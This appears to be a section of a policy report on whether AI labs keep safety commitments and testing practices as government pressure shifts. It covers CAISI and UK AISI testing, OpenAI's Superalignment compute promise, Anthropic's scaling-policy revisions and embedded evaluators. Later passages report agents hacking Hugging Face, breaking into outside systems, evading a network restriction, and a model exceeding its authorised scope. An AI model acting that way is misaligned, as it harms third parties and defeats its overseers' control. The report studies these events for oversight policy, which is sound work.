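The cancelled summer round also makes it possible to see whether the companies keep giving without a new British round to join. OpenAI gave its $7.5 million after UK AISI had already found and selected the projects. If OpenAI and Microsoft give similar amounts to independent alignment research in 2027, the Alignment Project may have helped to establish a habit. If they stop giving, that would suggest they were responding to a convenient opportunity. Either result would need to be compared with what the companies gave before 2025 and with donations from companies that never joined.

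## Government testing of AI models across a change of administration

Labs take part in government testing of their models, so testing is better evidence of their own habits than grants to outside researchers. In January 2025 President Donald Trump revoked the policy behind the American testing programme, but the testing continued. This is the nearest thing to a natural experiment on AI labs, a real event that changes people's circumstances much as an experimenter would. The labs kept cooperating, and three more companies joined in 2026, which suggests that the labs had not cooperated mainly to please the previous administration. But the government had withdrawn only the policy, not the testing, and from the spring of 2026 it gave labs strong new reasons to cooperate.

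### The promises of 2023

In July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight voluntary commitments to President Joe Biden's White House. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. The companies promised, among other things, to have their own staff and outsiders look for dangerous behaviour in their models, to share information about risks with governments and each other, and to protect their models' weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft. They intended to keep these promises until regulations covering the same issues came into force. In 2023 Biden also issued an executive order that placed mandatory requirements on developers.

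Wang, Huang and colleagues, in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, checked whether the 16 companies had kept their promises. They divided the eight commitments into 30 indicators, such as whether a company had a programme for detecting insider threats. A company scored a point for each indicator that its own public documents showed it had met. OpenAI scored highest, at 83.3%, and Apple lowest, at 13%. The average was 54%.

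Companies did worst on securing model weights, with an average score of 17%. Eleven of the 16 scored zero, so the other five (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI) must have averaged a little over 50%. Some of the eleven build few models of their own, so they had little to protect.

A company with a low score may still have kept its promise, because companies had agreed to publish information for only one of the eight commitments, and a lab has good reason not to describe its defences in public. Companies that signed early tended to score higher, but they may have signed early because they were already doing the work, so a high score doesn't prove that the promise changed anything. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies publish what they did for each commitment, partly so that outsiders can tell whether the commitments led them to do anything extra.

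The scores cover documents available by 31 December 2024, 20 days before Trump revoked Biden's order, so they are a useful baseline but can't show how companies behaved afterwards. Anyone repeating the exercise to find out would have to count only documents from after the revocation, because Wang and colleagues accepted evidence from any time since the start of 2023. Under that rule, a company that stopped all its safety work in 2025 could keep most of its points.

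### Testing without the order

The Biden administration set up the US AI Safety Institute within the Commerce Department in 2023. The institute signed its first testing agreements in August 2024, as Feiner reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic will share their models with the US government*. Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on 20 January 2025, his first day in office, according to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished*. He left the companies' voluntary commitments and the testing agreements in place.

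In June 2025 the administration renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented this as a move away from regulation "used under the guise of national security". But the centre kept evaluating whether models could help with cyberattacks or with biological and chemical weapons. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* describes its core function as largely unchanged, while RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* puts more weight on the change and describes a mandate reoriented around national security. A lab that cooperated in both periods therefore took part in a somewhat different programme after the change.

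On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and said that it had renegotiated its earlier ones. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased advanced models. Developers often gave it versions with safeguards reduced or removed so that evaluators could see what the models could do without them, which was much more access than they needed to give just to look cooperative.

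CAISI didn't say how many of these evaluations came after the revocation. If it worked at a steady pace from the first agreements on, about three-quarters of them, or roughly 30, came after it. The real share could be quite different, since the total also includes tests of models after their release.

The fifteen months from the revocation to April 2026 are the most informative part of this history. The president had just removed a legal requirement and was openly hostile to AI regulation, so labs had less reason than before to fear punishment for leaving. None is known to have left. But they also had little to gain from leaving. They had already agreed terms and arranged secure access, and continuing probably took little more than some staff time and the occasional delay. In return, government specialists tested their models at public expense. The clinics in Misiones were in a similar position,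 since they kept receiving the ordinary fee for prenatal visits after their bonus ended.

It isn't possible to calculate a persistence ratio because the service never stopped and every American lab experienced the revocation at the same time, leaving no comparison group.

### From invitation to pressure

In April 2026 Anthropic gave its new model, Mythos, to selected partners so they could strengthen their cyber defences before more people had access to it. According to Mondaq, the administration changed its approach to AI because of models like Mythos, which can find and exploit serious software flaws without human help. The White House was soon considering a formal government role in vetting every new model before release, and officials briefed Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on their early plans, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026).

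Trump postponed a signing ceremony on 21 May over concerns that an executive order on AI models could make American companies less competitive. The final version was milder, cutting the government's review period from 90 days to 30 (Taft, *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*), and he signed it on 2 June. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) describes the scheme as voluntary but advises developers to consider whether their release schedules should allow for the 30 days. The order also disclaims any authority to require a licence or advance clearance for AI models (Alston & Bird, *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses*).

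Within weeks the government had used other powers to restrict releases. Gold reports in *White House asks OpenAI to limit its next model release* that the government placed an export control order on Anthropic, which then withdrew its latest Mythos and Fable models. David Sacks, a White House AI adviser, blamed Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, for not cooperating when officials asked the company to fix a "jailbreak", a way around a model's safeguards. Amodei argued that the flaw was less serious than that, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic meeting with White House to resolve Mythos and Fable AI restrictions*.

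In late June the White House turned to OpenAI, asking it to release GPT-5.6 only to a small group of government-approved partners, and OpenAI agreed. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) calls this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. The following month, The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* cited a CNBC report that the two labs would need the government to approve the partners who received their most powerful models. A White House official still described participation as voluntary.

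Officials finished the framework for voluntary testing by 1 August, as the June order required. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* reported that they would discuss it with companies on 4 August. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reported that the framework was expected to resemble the evaluations already under way. The White House kept the text private, however. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, told Semafor that officials were creating a "de facto licensing regime". A company that had to guess what the government wanted, and had seen Anthropic's models disappear from the market, might well have regarded the tests as compulsory.

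### Less independence and less publicity

CAISI was losing control of its own work during the same months. In April the White House forced out its new director, Collin Burns, a former Anthropic and OpenAI employee, four days after he started. In May, while the executive order was still unfinished, officials told the centre to remove the announcement of its new agreements. In June, after Trump had signed the order, they told it to stop publishing its assessments, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. Staff kept testing models internally.

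By October the centre had a third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* reported a plan to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House because of coordination problems with the Commerce Department. In November, AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* cited two former officials who said that the White House had recently asked CAISSI officials to report to it informally. The centre still had no permanent director. Some critics feared that the White House could alter or suppress findings, while others thought that closer ties to the president might bring the centre more money.

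When results stopped being published, labs lost one possible reason to take part, because a company gets little public credit for a test nobody hears about. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* notes that companies don't have to publish the results of a review or even disclose that they took part. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, volunteered that the company had submitted its GPT-6 Astra model, and called the process "productive". If several labs had continued under these conditions with no threat from the government, that would have been good evidence of a norm, but refusing became more dangerous around the time publication ended.

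Secrecy could also weaken an existing norm if labs are willing to submit models for testing only when their rivals do, but can't tell whether their rivals are doing so. Companies that officials didn't brief on the framework may not even know what they would be agreeing to.

### Who gets to test first

American labs' years of voluntary cooperation with UK AISI are better evidence of a norm than their cooperation with CAISI, because Britain has less power than Washington to punish an American company that refuses. However, UK AISI is also a desirable partner in its own right, with about eight times CAISI's budget. It has evaluated more than 30 advanced models, according to CEPA's *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards*. A minister told the House of Lords in June 2026 that the institute was one of only a handful of organisations with access to Mythos and Fable before their release, according to Hansard's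 *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

On 24 September 2026 Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from British testers until the US government had reviewed them. Politico's sources were a senior US official and another person familiar with the matter, according to Reuters' *White House asks OpenAI, Anthropic to hold models from British testers*. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. The official told Politico that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model that comes out" (also quoted in Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*). A British official later confirmed the report to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*.

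The table shows what is known about UK AISI's access to recent models. Most of the details come from ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*.

| Model | Released | Did UK AISI have access before release? |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos and Fable | By June 2026 | Yes |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 1 September 2026 | No |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | Yes |
| Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna | 22 September 2026 | Unclear |

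Mythos 5.1 was the first Anthropic model that UK AISI had not been able to test before release. Anthropic told the institute that no organisation outside the United States had access, so it hadn't singled out the British testers. When it announced the model, Anthropic wrote that it was working with the US government to extend access to more domestic and international partners, according to *Ο Λευκός Οίκος ζήτησε από τις OpenAI και Anthropic να μην διαθέσουν* on the Greek news site enikos.gr. This suggests Anthropic was probably following the White House's wishes, but the company declined to comment on Politico's report, and no one has confirmed why access was limited.

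OpenAI's experience suggests that a lab can sometimes satisfy both governments. It submitted GPT-6 Astra for review in the United States, and UK AISI also tested the model before its release. The White House was asking labs to let American agencies go first, which did not rule out British tests. But if the American review takes most of the time between the end of training and the launch, British testers may have only a few days left, or none.

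This episode suggests that early access for UK AISI was never a firm enough norm for a lab to uphold when doing so meant a conflict with its own government. It doesn't show that labs had stopped valuing outside tests, because Anthropic could have believed that British testing was useful and still decided not to defy the White House three months after export controls had taken its models off the market. Labs seem to accept that governments should see powerful models early, but politics determines which governments see them.

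A larger budget for UK AISI can pay for better tests and make labs more eager to have them, but it can't oblige an American company to hand over a model. Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) describes fears in Britain that only Washington would end up reviewing advanced models. Oxford Martin School's *Oxford researchers warn Parliament that the UK cannot rely on access* similarly points to the June export controls, which showed how quickly a decision made abroad can cut off access.

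### Why labs kept taking part

The hope of government business probably played some part. In August 2026, *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) reported that large technology companies were proposing ideas to keep federal contracts flowing. But contracts are a poor explanation for Anthropic's behaviour. In March the Pentagon had designated the company a supply chain risk after it refused to loosen its restrictions on autonomous weapons, and Trump and his defence secretary had announced that the government would phase out Anthropic's tools over six months. The company was still fighting the government in two lawsuits when it renegotiated its testing agreement. It may have hoped to win the business back, since the White House was already working on guidance that would let agencies use its new models despite the designation.

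Google and xAI both won large Pentagon contracts in 2025, but neither had a testing agreement with CAISI until May 2026. So a large contract wasn't enough to bring a company into the programme, although it may have made companies less willing to leave once they had joined.

Fear of mandatory review fits the timing of the May agreements better. They came one day after news reports that Trump was considering such a review, and about a week after officials had briefed Google on their plans. A company that feared a mandate could hope to show that voluntary testing worked well enough without one. But such agreements usually take longer than a week to negotiate, so the talks had probably begun before the briefing. This explanation is also weak for 2025, when the government was removing requirements, although a company planning years ahead might have expected another president to restore them.

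Alarm about cyberattacks could explain why three companies joined in 2026 and not before. The labs would have shared the government's alarm, since a company whose model helped cause a major attack could face lawsuits and lose customers. OpenAI and Anthropic signed their first agreements more than a year and a half before Mythos appeared, so alarm over its abilities can't be why they signed. But it may be an important reason they stayed through the disputes of 2026. If so, their cooperation could weaken once the danger seems to have passed.

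The best evidence that a lab wanted the programme to continue for its own sake comes from OpenAI. When officials halted CAISI's public work in June, OpenAI argued for preserving the centre's power and giving it more resources and responsibilities, though no law required the company to do so. OpenAI also had a practical reason to defend CAISI, whose civilian staff had worked with it since 2024. The likely alternative was a larger role for national security officials, who might be quicker to delay a launch.

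None of these explanations rules out a norm. Engineers who have spent two years preparing models for government testers may now think it careless to release a model without outside tests, whatever their employer's lawyers think. But the labs' record can be explained without a norm, because the tests were useful and required little of them in 2025, and refusing was risky in 2026.

### If the testing stopped

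If the programme closed, it would be clearer whether safety norms last without government funding. CAISI had no permanent basis in law when the May agreements were signed. Some members of Congress had drafted bills to give it one, but none had passed. Its budget is $10 million a year. At the rate in its prospectus, Anthropic spends about that much on computing and infrastructure every five hours, so any leading lab could easily afford to replace the tests.

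Independent evaluation firms already offer a partial replacement for government testing, and Altman and Amodei have both promoted them as a check on their companies. Unlike a government, these firms have no authority over the labs, and AP notes that the labs can limit their access or dispense with their evaluations. Hiring one would therefore be weak evidence of a norm. The evidence would be stronger if a lab gave the firm what it had given CAISI, including models with their safeguards removed and enough time before launch, and then delayed a release because of the firm's findings.

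Researchers could also compare the companies. OpenAI and Anthropic had been in the programme for about 20 months when the other three joined, so if testing creates a habit, those two should be slower to give it up. Such a difference would prove little, because the companies chose when to sign. But if OpenAI and Anthropic dropped testing as soon as the government stopped asking for it, it would be hard to argue that the programme had created a lasting norm.

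## How long AI labs have kept their own safety commitments

A grant or testing programme might create a norm at an AI lab, but that norm would face the same pressures as labs' own promises. OpenAI and Anthropic have each dropped a major safety promise that had become hard to keep or looked likely to. But in 2026, after their models had broken into other organisations' systems, both companies also paused some of their training, apparently without being legally required to.

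### OpenAI's promise of computing power

On 5 July 2023 OpenAI announced Superalignment, a team that would look for ways to control AI systems much more intelligent than people. It promised this research "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" (*Introducing Superalignment*, 2023). OpenAI dissolved the team ten months later.

Six people familiar with the team told Kahn that it never received anything close to the 20% of computing power OpenAI had promised (*OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, 2024). OpenAI reviewed computing budgets every quarter, and its leaders routinely refused the team's requests for extra chips between reviews. According to Tech Brew, The New Yorker later reported that the team got about 1% to 2% of OpenAI's computing power, on its oldest hardware.

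OpenAI's promise of computing power was too vague for anyone to check. One of Kahn's sources said the team never learned whether it would receive 5% a year, or 1% or 2% a year for three years and the rest in the fourth. Under the second schedule, OpenAI could have given the team 1% or 2% in the first year and still been keeping its promise. The promise also covered only a fifth of the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023. If the company's computing power then grew tenfold, that fifth would be 2% of the new total. OpenAI had also promised the computing power to a research problem and expected many teams to work on it, so it could have counted other teams' work toward the promise.

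OpenAI didn't respond to Kahn's questions. Jan Leike, who had led the team with OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever, resigned and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, replied that the company needed to keep improving its safety work, and put more emphasis on testing models in development than on theories about future ones. OpenAI moved the team's work into its wider research, according to a Bloomberg report cited by Goldman (2024).

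Internal politics also contributed. Sutskever had voted to remove Altman in November 2023 and stopped directing the team after Altman returned. Five of Kahn's sources said the team's access to chips got worse after that, though another said the problem had existed from the start. Without Sutskever, the team had nobody influential enough to argue for its share.

OpenAI paid to recruit about 25 people for safety work but wouldn't cover the running cost, because other teams wanted the same chips. Arbel uses this case to argue for a tax credit, which would give a lab's "safety factions" a financial argument when managers divide up resources. But they would no longer have that argument once the credit expired. The government would also need a clear measure of safety spending, which OpenAI's promise lacked.

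### Anthropic's pledge to pause

For its first 29 months, the Responsible Scaling Policy that Anthropic published in September 2023 committed the company to pausing the development of larger models, or delaying their release, whenever its safety procedures couldn't keep up. Anthropic told the British government in *Responsible Capability Scaling* that this commitment was perhaps the most notable part of the policy.

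Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes a "public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. If a model in training became too capable for the security in place, the company wrote, "we will pause training until we have implemented the ASL-3 Security Standard". ASL-3 was a set of protections against theft and misuse by attackers without a government's resources.

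Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0*, which took effect on 24 February 2026, separates the company's own plans from stricter recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Its duty to delay now depends on what competitors are doing.

| Situation | Version 2.2 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic has a significant lead | Pause if the required safeguards aren't ready | Delay until there is a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or the lead is gone |
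| All leading competitors have strong safeguards | Same | Delay until Anthropic matches or exceeds them |
| A competitor goes ahead without strong safeguards | Anthropic may lower its own requirements, but must acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act | No commitment to delay |

The last row shows that the old pledge already had a footnote making an exception for cases where rivals were careless. The new policy makes competition a central consideration.

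Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons for the change in a post. Its tests often couldn't establish whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, which weakened its case for action by other companies and governments. Federal policy had shifted towards competitiveness. One company might be unable to provide the strictest safeguards alone, since a report by the research organisation RAND had called the highest level of security "currently not possible". The policy adds that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace. Semafor quotes an executive who told TIME that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead".

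Anthropic changed the policy in anticipation of this situation, which it accepts "has not yet arisen". It had put the ASL-3 safeguards into use in May 2025 and found the cost reasonable, and it promised to maintain or improve them. But it withdrew a promise about later safeguards that it expected to cost far more. A lab in the set-up cost example would do the same once the running cost exceeded the benefit. Withdrawing the promise may also have been more honest than keeping it when the company no longer expected to honour it.

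Anthropic's new policy resembles conditional cooperation in a public-goods game, which works best when players can see what the others contribute. But Anthropic admits that it often won't know enough to tell which situation applies.

Some of Anthropic's earlier changes were much smaller. A review in 2024 found that one set of tests had finished three days after the three-month deadline. Anthropic extended the interval to six months, explaining that the shorter one had led to rushed work. In the month it introduced the ASL-3 safeguards, it excluded sophisticated insiders from the threats its security had to withstand, because it judged that the risks at that level didn't require protection against them. Each change had a plausible reason, but a company that writes its own rules can also loosen them when they become inconvenient.

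Anthropic also added commitments to publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months, submit some of these reports to outside reviewers, and publish safety goals and grade its own progress. By April 2026 it had met two of the goals, according to Anthropic's (2026) log of policy changes. That month it also clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it saw fit. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, still included the appendix on competitors.

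### Published frameworks and the law

Labs have been more consistent about publishing safety frameworks, which describe how they will test for severe risks and respond to them. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, leading developers signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which included a promise to publish such frameworks. Some were already doing so. Anthropic reports that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted frameworks broadly similar to its own within a few months of September 2023.

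Publishing a safety framework is now a poor test of a norm because governments have begun to require it. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the code of practice under the EU's AI Act all call for developers to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks. New York's law takes effect in January 2027, according to Mondaq. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes the companies' own frameworks as a foundation for these rules. Legislators can therefore copy a voluntary practice and give it a lasting effect, even if the companies' commitment later weakens.

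Anthropic now addresses its legal duties in a separate compliance framework, which makes it easier to see what it still does voluntarily. It says its published safety goals are much more detailed than existing laws require. Continuing to publish them through several years of strong competition would be better evidence of a norm than just having a framework. But the pledge to pause was also voluntary, and a company can keep publishing a framework after removing its most demanding promise.

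### Pauses after the incidents of 2026

The pauses of 2026 are better evidence that labs will delay their own work for safety. In July, OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face. According to Axios, OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on the latest models it was preparing for release. It delayed its largest planned run until 28 August. Anthropic's models had broken into outside organisations' systems during security tests. On 31 August, the company reported that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused some riskier training for several weeks.

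OpenAI paused some work again in September. The Press Trust of India reported that the company paused training and other tool-using work with its most capable models after an agent in training evaded a network restriction and contacted an outside chatbot. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to earlier incidents in which agents had probed US government websites. On 28 September, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. In internal tests, the model hadn't reliably kept to what it was authorised to do.

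A written commitment is a poor guide to what a lab will do under pressure. Anthropic paused some training six months after it removed its general requirement to do so, whereas OpenAI had failed to deliver computing power it had promised. Because delaying training is costly, a decision to pause counts for more than a published promise.

However, the labs paused in response to failures that had already happened, and they had selfish reasons to do so. A company whose agents break into other people's computers faces lawsuits, and one that can't control a model may be unable to sell it. A lab that paused over a warning sign when no recent incident had embarrassed it would be better evidence of a norm. The pauses were also short, and outsiders had to rely mainly on the companies' own descriptions of them. By mid-November OpenAI was arranging for an outside evaluator to study its largest reinforcement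 learning run, so it had evidently resumed training on that scale or planned to.

### Evaluators inside the labs

On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company with employee-like access, and Altman promised the same for OpenAI. Researchers had recently left Anthropic, and Amodei was calling for slower development, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Amodei's promise also came after the summer's incidents.

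The White House accord followed on 29 September. Executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia agreed to monitor what their systems can do and whether they follow human intentions. They also agreed to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). The accord is voluntary. NPR took it as a signal that the government didn't plan to regulate for now, so companies that wanted to avoid regulation had a reason to sign.

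OpenAI took about two months to act on its promise. On 16 November it signed agreements with four evaluators, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Six people from Apollo will work inside OpenAI for four months, studying whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice, and will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask them to remove confidential information, but not findings simply because they are unfavourable. They can publish what an employee tells them only if they establish it independently or OpenAI formally confirms it. If OpenAI refuses, they can report that.

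The terms of OpenAI's agreements with evaluators are fairly strong, but the commentator thezvi argues in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that they fall short of Altman's promise. Evaluators get some of the resources that OpenAI's researchers use, depending on what each study needs, rather than an employee's general access. OpenAI linked the agreements to the White House accord and didn't mention Altman's earlier, more demanding promise. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the company calls this a first phase and plans longer engagements, so the gap may close.

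Anthropic chose the consulting company Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture directly and that the two companies already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the labs they assess. Anthropic is also discussing trials with non-profits, which would cover their own costs. Public funding could pay evaluators who would otherwise depend on the companies they examine.

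Access also depends on whether employees feel free to talk. In October OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. One of the two, Mikita Balesni, wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. If he is right, the dismissals could do more to set the norm inside OpenAI than the agreements signed a month later, as senior doctors' behaviour did in English intensive care units.

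Even a candid evaluator can't guarantee that a model is safe. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies the loss of control over AI, told NPR that it was very difficult to know whether results apply outside the settings tested. The first reports will show how much the evaluators could see, but outside evaluation would have to continue after the four-month pilot to become a lasting norm.

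### What labs spend on safety

Few spending figures exist to show whether a lab's commitment to safety is growing or shrinking. The best is still Anthropic's for one week in July 2026, when safety work used 6% of its research computing. Tom's Guide reports that Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years. Anthropic's minimum would average $200 million a year, about 1.1% of its computing and infrastructure costs at the early 2026 rate.

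The $1 billion isn't necessarily new money. The earlier rough estimate of Anthropic's safety computing comes to $108 million a year before salaries, so its existing work might already account for much of the $200 million.

Staffing figures are even less reliable. Tom's Guide repeats a claim from the film *The AI Doc* that more than 20,000 people work on artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most tasks), while fewer than 200 focus on AI safety. But UK AISI alone has more than 100 technical staff, so the film's count must either rely on a very narrow definition of safety or leave out many people.

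| Figure | Source | What makes it hard to check |
|---|---|---|
| 20% of computing power secured by July 2023 | OpenAI's promise | No agreed way to count it |
| 1% to 2% of computing power | Reporting on Superalignment | Unclear which total it is a share of |
| 6% of computing power for research and development | Anthropic | One week, and Anthropic decides what counts as safety |
| At least $1 billion over five years | Anthropic's expectation | May include existing spending |
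| Fewer than 200 people | *The AI Doc* | Unclear who counts |

Nobody can calculate a persistence ratio from these figures because none of them forms a series over several years. Embedded evaluators could help by applying a fixed definition of safety work to a lab's computing records and publishing the share of computing that meets it each year. The definition would have to exclude work that mainly makes a product more reliable, or a lab could raise its figure without doing anything about catastrophic risks.

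### Why the nuclear industry's institute lasted

The American nuclear industry is a more encouraging precedent. After Three Mile Island, power companies set up a safety body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which still inspects their plants. Arbel points out that it taught some norms before regulators codified them. However, the industry already had a federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which could shut plants down.

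The political scientist Joseph Rees, in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), attributes much of the institute's success to executives' belief that another serious accident at any plant could turn the public against all of them. Each therefore had a reason to care how the others ran their reactors. The institute's inspectors compared plants, and executives learned how theirs ranked. A company that ignored the institute's criticism also risked attention from the regulator.

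One AI lab's failures can also affect the others. The Federal Trade Commission, a US consumer protection agency, has opened an investigation into the whole industry, and the White House accord covers companies whose models weren't involved in the summer's break-ins. But blame can also fall on one company, as in California's lawsuit against OpenAI, which alleges 80 incidents that showed a loss of control and a culture that puts growth before safety. A rival might gain customers from that lawsuit, whereas a nuclear company had little to gain from an accident at another company's plant.

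The biggest difference between nuclear power companies and AI labs is competition. In 1979 most American power companies were regional monopolies, and state regulators set their prices. The companies could share safety lessons without losing customers to each other, and could often recover the cost of improvements through those prices. AI labs, by contrast, sell similar products to the same customers. Reactor designs also changed slowly, so inspectors could build up standards over many years, while evaluators of AI models have to revise their tests with each generation.

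The labs also lack a common inspector. OpenAI and Anthropic chose their own evaluators and agreed terms separately, so the results may not be comparable. Anthropic suggests in its policy that independent bodies could review every developer's safety case until governments take over. Such a system would be closer to the nuclear institute, especially if the labs' chief executives had to see each other's results. But a voluntary body for AI would have nobody with clear legal authority to turn to if a company refused to improve, whereas the nuclear institute could count on a regulator.
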